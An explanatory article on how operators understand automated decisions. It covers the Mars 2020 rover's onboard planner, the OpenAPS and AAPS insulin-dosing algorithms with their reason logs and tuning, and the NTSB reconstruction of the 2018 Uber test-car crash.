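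Crosscheck was in daily use by March 2021, a month after landing. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as the tool that explains why an activity cannot be scheduled.

### Lifting the early limits

To keep activities mostly in order during the first phase of the rollout, JPL had the ground software add constraints to every plan. Dependencies kept activities in sequence and reduced overlap, and other constraints limited how far an activity could move in time. Connell and colleagues thought the extra development was worthwhile because it built trust and gave testers more time to check the later features.

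Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, writes that the limits also restricted plans too much for the rover or its users to take full advantage of the planner. Once operators were used to writing constraints and could see the savings in time and energy, lifting the limits became the team's top priority apart from urgent fixes. Waldram does not mention a numerical test for when the operators trusted the planner enough.

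*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the team's criteria for going back to the old system, most of them about workload. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but if several one-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, managers would reconsider. The team's rough formula for the burden of workarounds multiplied the complexity of each by how long it would be needed and added up the results for each job. By March 2025, planning a single sol took less than six hours on average.

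Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that nearly all long autonomous drives now start earlier than they would have under fixed times. Operators also often set a later cutoff. Together, these changes added tens of meters to an average drive and nearly 800 meters in the first year. These figures are estimates because they depend on what the old system would probably have done.

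### Wider time windows and extra heating

Operators often group several observations into one activity, and each observation has its own time window. At first, the software allowed the group to start only when all the windows overlapped. If one observation could start between 11:00 and 13:00 and another between 12:30 and 14:00, the group could start only between 12:30 and 13:00. JPL chose this rule to avoid breaking promises to the science teams, but the teams found it too strict. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the teams accepted a looser rule that should still work 99 percent of the time.

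Wider windows also help when the hardware warms up slowly. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, part of the arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than expected from the models or any earlier experience. The rover waited, and the constraints on the arm activity and all the activities after it were loose enough to allow the delay. Verma and colleagues say this saved the arm work and a later drive, and avoided two extra planning cycles. Under the old system, slow heating had caused activities to fail eight times between sols 142 and 777.

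Some activities cannot have a wide window. Suppose an observation must start between 13:00 and 13:10, but its heaters, due to finish at 13:00, need another 12 minutes. The rover then drops the observation, even though it was otherwise ready to run. Engineers call this a "nuisance dropped activity".

To prevent this, COCPIT, the planning program, adds a helper activity whenever a heated activity can shift by less than 15 minutes. The helper starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and begins heating sooner. In the example, the heaters would be ready at 12:52. As Chien notes, this keeps the rover awake longer and the hardware warm for 20 more minutes, and the rover may have to begin heating when the air is colder. The operators accept this small, regular waste of energy to avoid losing an occasional observation.

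### Optional activities and unused energy

Crosscheck can correctly report why the scheduler dropped an activity even when the forecast the scheduler used is wrong. For example, it may report that the scheduler dropped an activity for lack of energy. But the ground model tends to underestimate the available energy, so the rover might well have had enough, and an operator who deletes the activity may lose an observation unnecessarily.

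Marking the activity as optional is often better. In the sols that Chien analyzed, optional activities added about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities. They are especially useful for studying the atmosphere. In one case, the rover recorded a dust devil movie two hours earlier than planned, at a better time.

Even so, the rover has energy to spare. Verma and colleagues report that in its first year the planner saved about 10 percent of the generator's output, but the rover could not use about half of that energy. The unused half was more than twice what the rover used for driving in the same period. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90 percent full.

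These figures suggest that the operators' energy settings are too cautious, although some of the surplus comes from activities that failed and so used less energy than planned. Waldram proposes reconciling the power models, adding more optional activities and letting the battery run lower. Running the battery lower would leave less reserve if something goes wrong, so it makes sense to improve the models first.

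### The anomaly reports

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of incidents, surprises and anomalies. Waldram links 25 of them, about one in six, to the new planning system, but that count includes anything that was new compared with the old way of working. Without a comparable figure for the old system, the count does not show whether the planner made operations more or less reliable.

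Six of the 25 reports concerned activities that failed. Waldram attributes 3.5 of these failures to faulty heating data, 1.5 to flight software and 1 to a ground process. One failure, in which the planner did not schedule an activity, had more than one cause, so it is split between heating data and flight software. In the other software failure, operators started a plan in an unusual way, and a flaw caused the rover to reject the plan file. Reich and Chien also count six reports about the planner in flight, but these may not be the same six.

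There was roughly one failure report for every 1,300 activities that the rover had run by January 2025. The true failure rate could be higher, because a dropped activity may not lead to a report. Other reports involved activities that ran later or earlier than expected, inconsistent power models, and mistakes in how the ground software represented activities that could run together. People found far more of the problems on the ground, including in simulation, than on the rover.

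The reports led to bug fixes, new procedures and ground tools that catch more of the fragile cases automatically. JPL kept using the planner, which had run for more than 700 sols by December 2025, according to Chien.

### How much operators should see

Hazelrig and colleagues argue that software should handle as much as possible without operators seeing it. At first, operators had to add the extra heating themselves, which was tedious, and it was very hard to train a large team to do it consistently. Teaching operators even a simple new concept took a seminar, and a complex one also needed new software to reduce the work. Hazelrig and colleagues would rather have software handle such problems automatically than have operators go down the "FSW [flight software] behavior rabbit hole".

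Connell and colleagues say that more features do not always make software better, because each one adds to the operators' mental load. The rover can handle more complicated dependencies than the planning tools let operators write. The researchers also found that getting people to agree on the new process and earning their trust was often harder than developing the software.

However, Hazelrig and colleagues describe problems when software hides too much. Workarounds in the heating software reduced the safety margins without the operators seeing it, and the rover sometimes seemed to violate the laws of physics. Experienced operators could recognize and fix a bad command, but these failures were unfamiliar and left them feeling helpless. Hazelrig and colleagues think people tolerated this only because the planner was so beneficial.

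Operators need to know when the heating software has reduced a margin or changed a start time, but they do not need to know how the software works. Hazelrig and colleagues advise showing users the system's biases so that users can work with those biases. The helper activity is a good compromise because the software decides when to add one, but it is a separate activity in the plan, so an operator can see why the rover will wake up 20 minutes early.

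## Automated insulin delivery that states a reason for each decision

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many wear a pump that supplies it. An automated insulin delivery system adds a glucose sensor and a program that adjusts the pump about every five minutes. OpenAPS, an open-source project begun in about 2015, lets patients build such a system themselves. With each decision, up to 288 times a day, its program writes a short text in a field called "reason". The operator, usually the patient or a parent, can read the text on a phone minutes later, whereas the Perseverance rover sends no reasons because its radio link is limited.

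Several newer apps use the same algorithm. The best known is AAPS, formerly AndroidAPS, which runs on Android phones. Its version 4.0.0 came out on 31 October 2026. Trio and iAPS are similar apps for iPhones.

The OpenAPS designers consider understandable decisions a safety feature, because operators can adapt the system to their own diabetes if they can see what it is doing and why. The program therefore uses the settings already in patients' pumps and the arithmetic patients already use to work out a dose. The designers avoided machine learning and complex models of how the body responds to insulin.

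### The settings and the formulas

The OpenAPS documentation gives an example record in which glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling. The table explains the main terms with the values from that record.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Basal rate | Background insulin that the pump delivers all day | 1.1 units an hour |
| Insulin on board | Insulin still active in the body, beyond the scheduled basal | 0 units |
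| Sensitivity factor | How far one unit lowers glucose | 40 mg/dL |
| Carbohydrate ratio | Grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers | No effect here |
| Target range | Where the operator wants glucose to be | 115 to 120 mg/dL |
| Deviation | Change over the next half hour that insulin does not explain | −15 mg/dL |

Insulin on board can be negative when the pump has delivered less than the scheduled basal for a while, because the body then has less insulin than the schedule would have provided.

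The formulas below come from a copy of the program that the GitHub user tmecklem posted as *Determine Basal* in August 2017. The program first works out how much glucose should change in five minutes because of insulin alone. It subtracts this from the change the sensor measured and multiplies the difference by six, on the assumption that the trend will last for half an hour. It can then estimate where glucose will end up:

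- Deviation = 6 × (measured change − expected change)
- Eventual glucose = current glucose − sensitivity factor × insulin on board + deviation

Next comes a safety check on the current reading:

- Safety threshold = lower target − 0.5 × (lower target − 40)

Below this threshold, the program normally stops the insulin, though it can resume the basal rate if glucose is already recovering. Above it, the program compares the eventual glucose with the target range and calculates how much insulin to add or withhold:

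- Insulin required when glucose is heading too high = (lowest forecast − middle of target range) ÷ sensitivity factor
- Insulin required when glucose is heading too low = 2 × (eventual glucose − middle of target range) ÷ sensitivity factor
- Temporary rate = basal rate + 2 × insulin required

The second formula gives a negative number, which is the insulin to withhold. According to a comment in the code, the doubling is for extra protection against low glucose. The temporary rate runs for half an hour, so the 2 in the last formula converts the amount of insulin to units per hour, which is how pumps express rates.

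### Tracing a reason to the code

The reason in the example record is "Eventual BG 95<115, setting -1.15U/hr", where BG means blood glucose. With no insulin on board, the eventual glucose is 110 − 15 = 95. The safety threshold is 115 − 37.5 = 77.5, so the current reading of 110 does not trigger an emergency stop. But 95 is below the lower target of 115, so the insulin required is 2 × (95 − 117.5) ÷ 40 = −1.125 units. The temporary rate is then 1.1 − (2 × 1.125) = −1.15 units an hour.

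A pump cannot remove insulin, so in practice a negative rate is set to zero. Half an hour at zero withholds 0.55 units, which should leave glucose 22 mg/dL higher than it would have been. This modest correction is almost exactly the gap between 95 mg/dL and the middle of the target range.

An operator can find where the text came from by searching the code for "Eventual BG". The phrase occurs in several branches, but only one follows it with a "less than" sign and the lower target. The program adds more words as it continues through that branch, and these narrow down the decision further.

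| Words after "Eventual BG 95 < 115" | Situation | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| "but Delta … > expectedDelta" | Glucose is already rising fast enough | Usually returns to the basal rate |
| "bolus snooze" | The patient recently took a bolus, a dose given all at once | Keeps the basal rate |
| "is a lot less than needed" | The current temporary rate withholds too much | Raises the rate |
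| "temp … ~< req" | The current temporary rate is low enough | Leaves it alone |
| "setting …" | None of the above | Sets a new, lower rate |

The code branch that writes the reason also sets the rate, so the record is usually accurate, but the text in the example is incomplete. An operator who took 115 as the target and did not know about the doubling would calculate a rate of 0.1 units an hour and be unable to explain the −1.15.

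The code in tmecklem's copy starts each reason with more information, including the deviation, the sensitivity factor and the target. But for the same inputs it would end with "Eventual BG 95 < 115" and leave out the rate, because it adds "setting" only for a rate of zero or more, or for a long enough pause. The example must therefore come from a different version. The safety threshold has also varied. In the OpenAPS design description, the default is 30 mg/dL below the target range, which would be 85 here instead of 77.5. As with the rover, an operator who wants to retrace a decision needs the version of the software that made it.

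### When the reason is wrong

One branch in tmecklem's copy can write a false reason. The program stops insulin if glucose is below the safety threshold and any of three things is true: glucose is not rising, it is rising more slowly than expected, or it is below 60. In all three cases, the program writes that the measured change is smaller than the expected change.

Suppose the target is 100, glucose is 55 and rising by 5 every five minutes, there is no insulin on board, and insulin stays active for five hours. The expected change is 0.5. The program stops the insulin because 55 is below 60, but the reason it gives ends with "minDelta 5 < expectedDelta 0.5". A reader can see that this is false but needs the code to find the real cause. The decision is sensible. The explanation is wrong because the programmer wrote one sentence for three conditions, which is an easy mistake in any program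 that assembles explanations from fixed phrases.

A faithful reason can also mislead if the sensor is wrong. Sleeping on a sensor can restrict the blood flow around it and cause a false low reading. The program then withholds insulin and correctly gives the low reading as its reason, but nothing in that text indicates that the patient's glucose was normal.

### Changing the sensitivity factor from 40 to 50

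A higher sensitivity factor means each unit lowers glucose further, so the calculated doses are smaller. In an example from DiabetesNet, glucose is 230, the target is 110 and the factor is 40. The dose is the difference of 120 divided by 40, or 3.0 units. With a factor of 50, the dose is 2.4 units, which is 20 percent less.

The effect is larger if the patient has insulin on board, because the program now also expects that insulin to lower glucose further. In the record with a glucose of 110, the new factor changes the reason text but not what the pump does.

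| Calculation | Factor of 40 | Factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction from 230 to 110 | 3.0 units | 2.4 units |
| The same with 1 unit on board | 2.0 units | 1.4 units |
| Temporary rate in the example record | −1.15 units an hour, so zero | −0.70 units an hour, so zero |

Safety limits can also hide the change. If the program made the first correction through a temporary rate, it would calculate 7.1 units an hour with the old factor and 5.9 with the new one. However, OpenAPS limits the rate to three times the highest scheduled basal rate, among other limits. For a patient with a basal rate of 1.1 units an hour all day, that limit is 3.3, so the pump would at first deliver the same amount with either factor. OpenAPS also limits insulin on board, and in the original design this limit is zero unless the operator raises it. With that default, the program would add nothing to the basal rate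 with either factor.

When the program reaches one of these limits, it adds a phrase to the reason field. An operator who sees "maxSafeBasal" or "max_iob" there knows that the limit determined the dose. Without that phrase, an operator who changed the sensitivity factor and saw the same dose might conclude that the factor does not matter.

### Reading the reasons before automation starts

AAPS makes new operators approve its decisions before the app can act alone. In this "open loop" mode, the app suggests a temporary rate, with its duration and reason, and the operator chooses whether to carry it out. AAPS rejects a suggestion after about nine minutes because newer readings may have made it out of date. Operators must complete five of the app's ten training stages, called objectives, in this mode. The fifth is about understanding the suggestions. The next stage lets the app reduce insulin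 automatically, and the one after that lets it add insulin too.

The app also draws its forecasts on the glucose graph. According to AAPS, one line shows the effect of insulin alone, another adds the food the patient has entered, a third allows for food they did not enter, and a fourth shows what would happen if the pump stopped. If any line falls below the safety threshold, the app withholds insulin even if glucose is currently high. An operator can often see why the app is not treating a reading of 200 by finding the lowest line.

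Some reasons lie outside the dosing algorithm. When AAPS 4 receives duplicate sensor readings, it switches to a mode that can reduce insulin but gives no corrections. It displays a message giving the cause, and the operator has to switch back by hand. Someone who looked only at the dosing record could spend a long time on the sensitivity factor before noticing that the mode had changed.

Loop, an iPhone app with a different algorithm, explains its doses mainly through a chart of its glucose forecast. Loop's *Algorithm Overview* describes the chart as a way to communicate the reason for the current dose. The forecast assumes that insulin delivery will not change, although the app will change it, so a line heading towards 40 shows what would happen without a change and is therefore a reason to act. Loop's *Glucose Prediction* explains that operators can tap the chart to see the separate effects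 of insulin, carbohydrate, recent forecast errors and the current trend. This makes it easier to see which factor matters most, but it gives the operator no phrase to search for in the code.

### Looking for a pattern and changing one setting

Automation makes a wrong setting harder to notice. If the basal rate is too low, the program keeps adding insulin, and glucose may stay near the target. The mistake shows up as positive insulin on board night after night. Operators therefore use the record of what the program did, as well as the glucose graph, to adjust the settings.

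The tuning guide from AAPS, which began as one user's tips on the chat platform Discord, tells operators to work with their care team and describes a slow procedure:

1. Switch off automatic adjustments, but leave the basic loop running to reduce the risk of low glucose.
2. Watch glucose and insulin on board for several days, without manual doses or temporary targets.
3. Look for something that happens at about the same time almost every day.
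4. Change one setting by a small amount. The guide's example is a 10 percent change in the basal rate around 1 p.m.
5. Watch for a few more days before deciding on another change.

Changing one setting at a time matters because different settings can produce the same symptom. If glucose stays too low, the sensitivity factor may be too aggressive or the basal rate may be too high. If the operator changes both and glucose rises, they cannot tell which change helped, or whether one of them made things worse.

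The sources differ on how long to wait. iAPS's *Optimizing and Troubleshooting Your Settings* describes checking insulin on board on waking, adjusting the basal rates by 10 percent and checking again the next morning. This is quicker than the AAPS approach but less safe, because a single night can be unusual for many reasons. Insulin also takes a while to act, so another AAPS page places a basal change one to two hours before the rise or fall it is meant to correct. The tuning guide's example of a change at 1 p.m. for a problem at 1 p.m. does not seem to allow for this delay.

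The guide also includes a test of the carbohydrate ratio. Suppose a patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and the pump delivers 10.8 units over the next six hours, with the same glucose and insulin on board at the end as at the start. A scheduled basal rate of 0.8 units an hour accounts for 4.8 units, so the other 6.0 units covered the meal, a ratio of one unit for every 10 grams.

A longer test makes the result less accurate if the basal rate is wrong, although the guide says it does no harm because the operator subtracts the basal insulin anyway. If the patient needs 0.9 units an hour but the basal rate is set to 0.8, a six-hour test counts 0.6 units of background insulin as part of the meal, and a twelve-hour test counts 1.2. This is a good reason to settle the basal rate first, as the guide recommends, and to end the test soon after digestion finishes.

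### Illness, exercise and uncounted food

The program can calculate a deviation but cannot identify its cause. If glucose rises by more than expected after lunch, the patient may have eaten more than they entered, or the carbohydrate ratio may be wrong. A blocked or poorly absorbing infusion site, an infection, or stress can cause the same rise, and the reason field contains the same number whatever the cause.

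The AAPS guide excludes days with illness, stress, exercise or extreme weather from basal tests. It also warns that the app may show no remaining carbohydrate while the patient is still digesting. Negative insulin on board in the morning might mean that the basal rate is too high, but exercise or too large a dose at dinner might also cause it.

Operators can help by recording events that the machine cannot detect. A note such as "cold, day 2" may explain a week of high readings better than anything in the dosing record. The rover's engineers have an easier problem, because they know what the rover was doing and can measure most of what affects its battery. A pump relies on one noisy sensor, and the patient's insulin needs change from day to day.

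### How Autotune derives new settings

Autotune is a program that does some of this tuning automatically. It uses past glucose readings, insulin doses and food entries to estimate new basal rates, a sensitivity factor and a carbohydrate ratio. According to OpenAPS's *Autotune*, the program first assigns each glucose reading to one of these settings. It assigns readings after a meal to the carbohydrate ratio until the food has been absorbed and glucose is no longer rising unexpectedly. It assigns other readings to the basal rates if glucose is rising on average or if insulin beyond the basal rate is having little effect, and to the sensitivity factor otherwise.

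Autotune then calculates what change would have removed the deviations and applies a fraction of it. For basal rates it applies 20 percent, spread over the three hours before the deviation. For the sensitivity factor and the carbohydrate calculation it applies 10 percent. Suppose the sensitivity factor is 40 and each day's data indicate that it should be 45. Autotune would set it to 40.5 after the first night, about 42.6 after a week and 44.5 after three weeks. This limits the effect of one unusual day, but it also means that Autotune takes weeks to adjust fully to a real change in the patient's needs.

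A second limit applies to the total change. By default, Autotune keeps each basal rate between 70 and 120 percent of the value in the pump. If Autotune keeps reaching one of these limits, a person has to decide whether to change the underlying setting. OpenAPS's *Understanding autotune* reports that most people review three to four weeks of results before they make a lasting change.

The web version highlights suggestions that differ from the current setting by at least 10 percent. Next to each hourly basal rate, it shows how many days supplied usable readings and how many days it had to fill in from neighboring hours. These counts are useful because a suggested rate looks equally precise whether it rests on readings or on filled-in values. Diabettech's *Autotune* describes a user who reviewed two months of results and who, on a typical day, was still absorbing food from 7:30 to 10:30, 12:30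 to 16:30 and 19:00 to 23:00. Autotune could do little specific tuning in those 11 hours.

Autotune depends heavily on complete food entries. If a patient often has an unrecorded snack at 4 p.m., the program detects an unexplained rise in glucose and tries to increase the basal rate in the preceding hours. On a day without the snack, the extra insulin could cause low glucose. OpenAPS advises people who do not log food to ignore the suggested carbohydrate ratio and look mainly at basal rates overnight and away from meals.

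### When the settings change by themselves

Autotune changes settings over weeks, while a second program, autosens, adjusts them within hours. Autosens uses deviations from the last 8 and 24 hours to estimate whether the patient is more or less sensitive to insulin than usual. At a ratio of 0.8, it raises a sensitivity factor from 40 to 50 and cuts the basal rate by a fifth. It can also raise the target range. In the example record, the lower target would rise from 115 to 129, so the stated reason would include a target the operator never entered.

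Autosens summaries can be hard to interpret. OpenAPS's *Auto-sensitivity mode (Autosens)* includes a log from December 2017 that ends with "Sensitivity normal" because only 12 of the 33 deviations (36 percent) were negative, and the program looks for more than 50 percent. But 15 of the 33 were zeros that the program added, apparently to make up for a lack of data, and six more were neutral values that it adds every two hours.

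The 12 negative values seem to be artificial too. Autosens adds one every five minutes while the patient has a high temporary target, for example during exercise, and the log marks all the sensor readings from those two hours as excluded. The program therefore appears to have reported "normal" without using any real readings. An operator could work this out from the detailed log, but few would count the symbols.

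Automatic adjustment can also interfere with an operator's experiment. When OpenAPS runs Autotune every night and the operator changes a basal rate in the pump at noon, the new rate doesn't take effect until after midnight unless they run Autotune by hand. Until then, the results reflect the old rate. Setting both autosens limits to 1 turns off autosens but also stops Autotune from making changes.

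Some newer versions continually recalculate the sensitivity factor from the current glucose and recent insulin use. AAPS's *Releases* explains that since version 3.3 this feature, called Dynamic ISF, ignores the factor in the operator's settings unless past data are missing. An operator who changes the factor from 40 to 50 while the feature is on will usually see no difference. In one formula used by Boost, a variant of AAPS, the factor depends on a weighted average of insulin use over the last eight hours, day and week, so the operator would need a week of earlier doses to recompute a single dose.

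Autotune in the Trio app calculates past deviations with the sensitivity factor from the operator's settings, but the pump had been using other values. Trio warned that the suggested changes were likely to be wrong as a result. Autotune also cannot handle sensitivity factors that vary by time of day. Trio later removed Autotune until someone can rewrite or replace it.

A decision record therefore has to include the parameter values in use at the time, even if the operator's settings have not changed. The AAPS main screen shows both the operator's setting and the value in use where it can. In an example with glucose in mmol/L, it displays "80% 2.0 ↗ 2.5", meaning that the program has raised the factor from the operator's 2.0 to 2.5.

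### What the trials measured

The main trial of the OpenAPS algorithm is CREATE, which Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. For 24 weeks, 97 children and adults in New Zealand used either a version of AndroidAPS or a pump and glucose sensor without automation. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent with AndroidAPS and fell from 58 to about 55 percent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

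This is good evidence that the tested version of the system works, but it doesn't show whether the reason field helps people tune their settings, because the comparison group had neither the automation nor the explanations. To measure the effect of the explanations, a trial would have to give both groups the same algorithm and show the reasons to only one.

Commercial systems also achieve large improvements without such detailed explanations. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) tested the Control-IQ+ system in 319 adults for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48 to 64 percent with the system and from 51 to 52 percent with usual treatment. The difference was again about 14 points. These patients had a different type of diabetes and started with a lower time in range, so the trials do not show that the two systems are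 equally good, but they suggest that automation alone could account for most of the benefit in CREATE.

The evidence for using the record to tune settings is much weaker. It consists mostly of guides by experienced operators describing what worked for them, and individual cases such as Diabettech's two months of Autotune results. The procedure makes sense because it follows the usual rules for a fair experiment, but many people who follow it may end up with settings no better than before, or may improve mainly because they pay more attention to their diabetes.

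### Systems with fewer settings

Commercial systems differ in how much they let operators change. Control-IQ uses the patient's own basal rates, sensitivity factor and carbohydrate ratio. In automatic mode, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G calculates the basal insulin and sensitivity itself, and operators mainly adjust the target, the carbohydrate ratio and the assumed duration of insulin action. Of the three, the iLet leaves operators the least to adjust. It starts from the patient's body weight and adjusts its dosing based on its own results, and the user enters only whether a meal is larger or smaller than usual.

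The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, found that patients using the iLet spent 11 percentage points more time in range than those on standard care. A system like this suits people who do not want to study their insulin records, and clinics that lack the staff to adjust settings for every patient. It also has no sensitivity factor that someone could enter incorrectly. But an operator who notices a problem every afternoon has little to adjust, even if they know exactly what is causing it.

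OpenAPS gives that operator far more control but requires more work. The code page for its original algorithm, *oref0*, warns that this is not a "set and forget" system and that the operator is responsible for its performance. Because more settings can cause the same symptom, each record is also harder to interpret. The extra control is most useful to people with unusual routines or rapidly changing needs who have time to test one change after another.

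AAPS lets users change most settings but fixes some outer limits in the code. For a child, it caps the temporary basal rate at 2 units an hour, whatever the parent enters.

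## The 2018 Uber test-car crash reconstructed from its logs

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not brake for her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's logs. It relied largely on Uber to explain the rules behind the car's actions, whereas OpenAPS users can look up a decision in the published code.

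### The records and the timeline

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. It drove itself on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software identified objects and predicted their movements using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

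The investigators built a timeline from Uber's summary of the data and a playback of the sensor readings, which Uber provided at their request. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash lists the team members as an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's group and a Volvo director. Volvo's control modules also recorded the car's movements around the impact. Those records matched Uber's data, but no independent system recorded how Uber's software classified Herzberg.

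Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Phoenix New Times that the company had given the NTSB "complete access" to information about its technology. The NTSB's reports do not mention investigators reading or running the code themselves.

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software labeled unknown objects "other", and "static" means that it predicted the object would stay where it was.

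| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the car or driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car speeds up as the speed limit rises |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
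| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; car suppresses braking for 1 second |
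| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Driver takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | Driver brakes |

The car slowed by about 4 mph before the alert because it was going to turn right at the next intersection. Someone who had only the speeds might think it was braking for Herzberg.

### Why the predicted path kept changing

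The software predicted an object's path from the typical goal of that type of object and the object's tracking history, the positions where the software had already detected it. The typical goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the tracking history. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object that had not yet moved.

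The logs show that when the software reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, 4.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay still. At 3.9 seconds, still classifying her as a vehicle, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Its predictions changed in the same way after it first classified her as a bicycle. An engineer might suspect that the software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, but would need Uber's account or the code to confirm this.

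An exception to this pattern came at 1.2 seconds, when the software again reclassified her as a bicycle but immediately predicted a path in the car's lane. The NTSB notes that the software assigned her a goal straight away, but does not explain why it had not done so at 2.6 seconds.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash as an example and attributes it to the lost tracking history. The NTSB gives two further reasons for the wrong predictions: the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Neither source reports rerunning the old software on the crash data with only the history rule changed, which would have shown how much that rule mattered.

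### No goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk

The software had a category for pedestrians but assigned no goal to those who were not near a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The NTSB is not entirely clear about how this affected Herzberg. In one passage it writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian *because* she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it treats the classification and the missing goal as separate limitations. If a person's location affected the classification, adding a new goal would not have been enough to repair the software.

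The logs contain no "pedestrian" label and no crossing path, but they did not show why. The published timeline gives only the classification and path the software chose, without the alternatives, so investigators needed Uber's account to learn that the software had no crossing goal to assign. A decision record with the score for each classification would have shown whether "pedestrian" was a close second to "bicycle" or scored far lower.

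### The delay and the braking limits

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration, about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, or if the deceleration would have to change faster than 5 m/s³, a rate called jerk. At that jerk limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking.

In an emergency, the software followed three steps:

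1. It suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the driver, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.
2. If the driver had not taken over and the car could still avoid the collision within both limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If the car could no longer avoid the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

Uber said it had added the delay to prevent extreme maneuvers in response to false alarms. The third step meant that the car would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the alert as simultaneous with the delay, but the NTSB's timeline puts it at the end of the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact.

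The timeline has a one-second gap between the emergency and the planned slowdown. The gap alone is not enough to tell whether Uber had designed it or the software was slow or faulty. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, does not mention a delay, although investigators already knew from the car's data that the software had determined a need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. It cites Uber as saying that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and adds that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report instead describes a temporary delay, braking under certain conditions and a late alert, and gives the braking threshold as 7 m/s² instead of 6.5.

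The logs gave even less information about the two limits, because the car never braked hard enough to reach them. Investigators could have found these values without Uber's help only if the logs had stored them.

The jerk limit may have mattered more than the delay. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately under the old limits would still have left the car hitting Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would have fixed the most obvious fault but made little difference in this crash.

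### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with several changes.

| Function or parameter | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history after reclassification | Software discards it | Software keeps it |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
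| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Response to an unavoidable collision | Alert and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Staff in the car | One | Two |

Uber had planned some of these changes, both technical and operational, before the crash. The NTSB does not mention any change to the 7 m/s² braking limit.

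Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should take priority.

Uber shortened the delay gradually and tested the effect before eliminating it. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This is encouraging, but the tests took place at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so they provide little evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

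### Rerunning the crash with the new software

The investigators asked Uber how the changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 meters, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

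The evidence is strongest for the classification, which came before the new software braked. After the braking, the recorded data no longer matched the car's position, which is the usual limit of replay. That limit matters less here because the car still had about 76 meters left and could have stopped in that distance by braking at 2.6 m/s², a little over a third of the maximum. A collision would therefore have been very unlikely.

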